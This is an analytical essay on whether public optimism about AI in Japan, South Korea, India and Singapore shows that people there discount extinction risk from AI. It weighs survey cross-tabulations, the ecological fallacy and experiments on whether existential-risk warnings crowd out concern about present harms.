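NDTV's *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord* opens with the fear of robots killing everyone and cites the same 25% as support for a Japanese "cultural embrace" of machines. The column is about Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who takes the danger seriously. In an online discussion of why Japan takes little part in debates on existential risk, Yamakawa came closer than Mikitani to stating the inference, writing that friendly robots in anime and a polytheistic outlook encourage optimism, "leading to underestimation of risks". He cited no poll, and he also blamed the language barrier, reluctance to contradict superiors and ignorance of how fast AI is advancing.

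The bluntest versions of this claim come from blogs. New Savanna's *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* (2022) answers "not the Japanese", based on comics, religion and a reader's remark that AI catastrophism hardly exists outside the United States. The reader admitted to speculating. The same blog's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) does use a poll, quoting a New York Times article which reported that 69% of people in China, but only 35% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. finews.asia's *China Ranks First for AI Love* says the Chinese do not seem prone to "existentialist doom-scrolling".

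Some versions of this argument concern national debate more than public opinion. *AI: The double-edged sword*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Navhind Times, contrasts American debates about existential risk with a more optimistic tone in India. It attributes the difference to the United States building the most powerful systems while India is more concerned with putting AI to use. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the "doomer" mindset a self-inflicted injury. Sacks contrasted the 83% of Chinese who saw AI as more beneficial than harmful with 39% of Americans. His comparison treats ordinary doubts about AI's benefits and fear of catastrophe as a single attitude.

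### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people in the country are excited about AI, or few are nervous about it.
2. Anyone who took extinction risk seriously would be nervous about AI and not excited.
3. Therefore, most people in the country do not take extinction risk seriously.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise about public feeling holds for South Korea and for affluent Indians online. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 58% of Singaporeans were nervous and only 47% of the Japanese were excited, so the premise fails for Singapore if it is about nervousness and for Japan if it is about excitement. Mikitani describes the Japanese mood as optimistic, but the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes it as pessimistic. The foundation's view rests partly on a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, which found more distrust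 of AI in countries where many people resent elites, such as Japan.

The premise that taking extinction risk seriously rules out excitement about AI is weaker. If taking the risk seriously means thinking that extinction has a real chance of happening, the premise is false for anyone who thinks that chance is small and the benefits are likely. If it means wanting governments to make the danger a priority, the premise is also doubtful, because people who love flying still want strict safety checks on aircraft. They may also be calm because they expect the authorities to do those checks, which fits the link between excitement and trust in regulation that FlowingData (2026) quotes from the magazine Rest of World.

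The premise is most plausible if taking the risk seriously means thinking about it often. Someone who thinks about human extinction every day is likely to feel uneasy when a pollster mentions AI. Low nervousness is therefore some evidence that people seldom think about the danger, though it is little evidence of whether they believe the danger is real.

### Likely benefits and a small chance of disaster

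Suppose a nurse in Singapore thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will bring better medicine and easier work over the next 30 years, and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. She can truthfully tell a pollster that AI products excite her, that they have more benefits than drawbacks and that extinction is unlikely. Many lifelong smokers are cheerful even though they accept a higher risk of dying from smoking than she faces from AI. Yet she may well want governments to put the danger ahead of almost everything else.

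Many Americans seem to be optimistic about AI while giving extinction some chance. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, estimated from an online poll in April 2023 that 48% of American adults expected more good than harm from AI. When it asked in June for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, only 13% said zero. If opinion did not change in between, at least 35% of Americans (48 + 87 − 100), or almost three-quarters of the optimists, held both views. Many may have had a tiny chance in mind, since the most common answer was about 1%, but half of Americans gave 15% or more.

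Excitement about AI could still be a clue to whether people believe in a serious extinction risk, but its usefulness depends on how much less excited those believers are than everyone else. Suppose 20% of a public think the chance of extinction is at least one in ten, and 60% of them are excited about AI, compared with 75% of the rest. Then 72% of the public are excited, and believers make up 17% of the excited people (12 of 72), only slightly less than their 20% share of the whole public. If only 20% of the believers were excited, they would make up 6% of the excited people (4 of 64), and excitement would be a much better guide to belief. National excitement figures do not show which case applies.

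### How many of the excited are nervous?

The AI Monitor partly tests this, because the same people responded to its statements about excitement and nervousness. In India, at least 42% of the 2026 sample agreed with both, or at least 53% of those who were excited. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest possible shares for each country.

| Country, 2026 | Excited | Of these, also nervous |
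|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 53–80% |
| Singapore | 61% | 31–95% |
| South Korea | 74% | 19–54% |
| Japan | 47% | 0–66% |

In India, more than half of the excited respondents said AI products made them nervous, so excitement there does not rule out unease. Some of these respondents may agree with every statement they are given, in which case the true share is lower. The South Korean figures are consistent with a large majority of excited people not being nervous at all, and the overlap between excitement and nervousness is even less certain in Japan. Nervousness about products is also very different from fear of extinction, so the Indian result makes it easier to believe that excited people could fear a catastrophe but does not show that they do.

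### From countries to individuals

The ecological fallacy is inferring how individuals' views are related from how country averages are related. Two imaginary countries of 100 people each show how this inference can mislead.

| | Fear extinction, among the excited | Fear extinction, among the rest | Fear extinction, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: 80 excited | 18 of 80 (23%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20% |
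| Country B: 40 excited | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 40% |

In both Country A and Country B, excited people are more likely than others to fear extinction. The national figures alone would suggest the opposite, because excitement is twice as common in Country A as in Country B and fear is half as common. The pattern within each country could arise if people who follow AI closely are both impressed and alarmed by what it can do. Dreksler and colleagues describe something similar in real surveys, where people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about some risks.

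Country averages don't suggest that optimism about AI displaces fear of it, either. In 2024, Japan had the smallest share of people excited about AI among the four countries (47%) and also the smallest share who expected a rogue AI in the coming year (21%). If optimism displaced fear, we would expect the Japanese to be the most fearful. Differences in how readily people agree with statements may explain some of this pattern.

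Only a cross-tabulation, which shows how the same people answered two questions, can show how the two attitudes are related. In separate polls of Americans in 2023, 48% expected more good than harm from AI in April, and 59% agreed in June that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The overlap could be anywhere from 7% to 48% of the population, so people who expected more good than harm might have been much less likely than others to agree, or they might all have agreed.

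Rethink Priorities compared individuals' answers across questions in its April poll of Americans. People who expected more harm than good from AI were much more likely to worry about it in daily life, and worry was more closely linked to this expectation than to the belief that AI might cause extinction. Those who expected more good were especially likely to oppose a pause in AI research. Optimism therefore goes with less worry among Americans, as the inference assumes, but this worry covered all of AI's negative effects, not just extinction.

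The nearest equivalent in Asia is Hankook Research's 2023 poll, in which at least 55% of South Koreans viewed a future with AI positively while agreeing that an aggressive AI could be a physical threat. Deltapoll could provide a closer one, because in October 2023 it asked the same people in Japan, Singapore and South Korea about extinction risk and about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

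### Low salience in the United States and Europe

If optimism were the reason Asian publics seldom think about extinction, more pessimistic publics should think about it more. But Americans are among the most pessimistic about AI, and most of them don't dwell on the danger. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, 59% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, and 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. At least 27% must therefore belong to both groups (59 + 68 − 100), which is nearly half of those who agreed.

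The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) cross-tabulates voters' views on extinction risk with whether they named AI as a top issue. The American magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% said extinction was likely but did not name AI. About 2% therefore did both. AI was a top-two issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 of every 27) and for 5% to 6% of everyone else (4 of every 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the two groups may not have differed at all.

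Believing that AI will probably end humanity therefore had little to do with treating AI as a leading political issue. The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, since a voter who put prices and health care first could still care a good deal about extinction. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger is theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The same may be true of voters in South Korea and India.

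European results are similar. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, although only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. The same paper reports that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. When the team tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, the messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

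Similarly, few people in the West name AI when asked what might end humanity, even in the countries least optimistic about its benefits. In mid-2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% mentioned AI. YouGov surveyed nine Western countries, where between 9% and 16% of people put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes. The share who thought AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks varied more, from about 25% in the least optimistic country to 49% in Spain.

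### Do extinction warnings crowd out present concerns?

Inferring from people's optimism about AI that they discount extinction risk assumes that hope leaves little room for fear. Critics of extinction warnings similarly assume that one fear leaves little room for another when they argue that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, discusses a well-known example, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an article written before India's 2026 AI summit, also argues that existential risk overshadows more immediate problems at international meetings.

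Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

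Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. The main contrary result came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the rating rose slightly in the third experiment.

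All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Ratings of the two kinds of risk also varied separately from person to person, so someone's fear of deepfakes or job losses doesn't reliably predict their fear of extinction. This is evidence against inferring views on extinction from polls about everyday AI, at least among Americans and Britons. The experiments included a group that read only about AI's benefits, which could show whether hope reduces fear of extinction, but the article focuses on the effects of extinction warnings.

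Reading five headlines is also brief exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result concerns individuals and leaves open whether extinction warnings shift institutions' attention and funding. India's summit shows why claims about individuals and institutions need separate evidence. According to a podcast by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the summit's framing deliberately did not lead with existential risk, yet more than 60% of its events were about safety, trust and cross-border cooperation. Both facts describe the organizers' priorities, not those of the Indian public.

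### What can be said for the inference

Few Japanese and South Koreans say AI makes them nervous, which could be evidence that they discount extinction risk. South Koreans, however, seem to have been calm about AI products but worried about where the technology was going. In 2025, 60% told Hankook Research that advances in AI made them feel fear, and in late 2024 South Koreans were about as likely as Americans to expect a rogue AI within a year (35% and 34%). At least 12% of South Koreans must also have supported making extinction risk a global priority in 2023 without saying that AI products made them nervous.

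The argument is stronger for Japan. Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, writes that existential risks from AI are "almost unheard of" among the Japanese public and politicians. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* describes lack of awareness as, until recently, the main hurdle to engaging Asia's middle powers. Both pieces are by people who work on AI safety in Japan, and Koskinen was asking for funding, so these are informed impressions, not measurements. They support the claim that the Japanese seldom think about extinction from AI, but they don't show that the Japanese consider it improbable, because people who haven't heard of a risk haven't judged how likely it is.

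Low nervousness can also mean that people have no settled view. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* makes this point about five European countries, including France and Germany, where 41% to 45% of people were neutral or undecided about AI's merits. Similarly, 27% of Japanese respondents chose neither "likely" nor "unlikely" when asked about a rogue AI.

Defenders can also dismiss South Korea's support for the extinction statement because agreeing is easy. They have a point, since people readily express concern about almost any disaster a pollster names. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, 37% about an asteroid impact and 25% about an alien invasion. But it is just as easy to agree that AI products are exciting, so anyone who discards the extinction result for this reason should discard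 the excitement figures too. Agreeing was also just as easy in Germany, yet 16 points fewer people agreed there. And when Hankook Research's poll made South Koreans choose one danger over the others, 17% still wanted society to prepare first for an aggressive AI.

No national poll has shown that people in India fear extinction from AI, but it is hard to treat their excitement about AI as a sign that they see no serious danger. The most optimistic Indian figures come from affluent internet users, and more than half of those who were excited were also nervous. Forrester found that 45% of online adults in large Indian cities considered AI a serious threat to society, and GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) lists India among the countries where concern about AI is higher in Generation Z. These answers could be about jobs or fraud rather than extinction.
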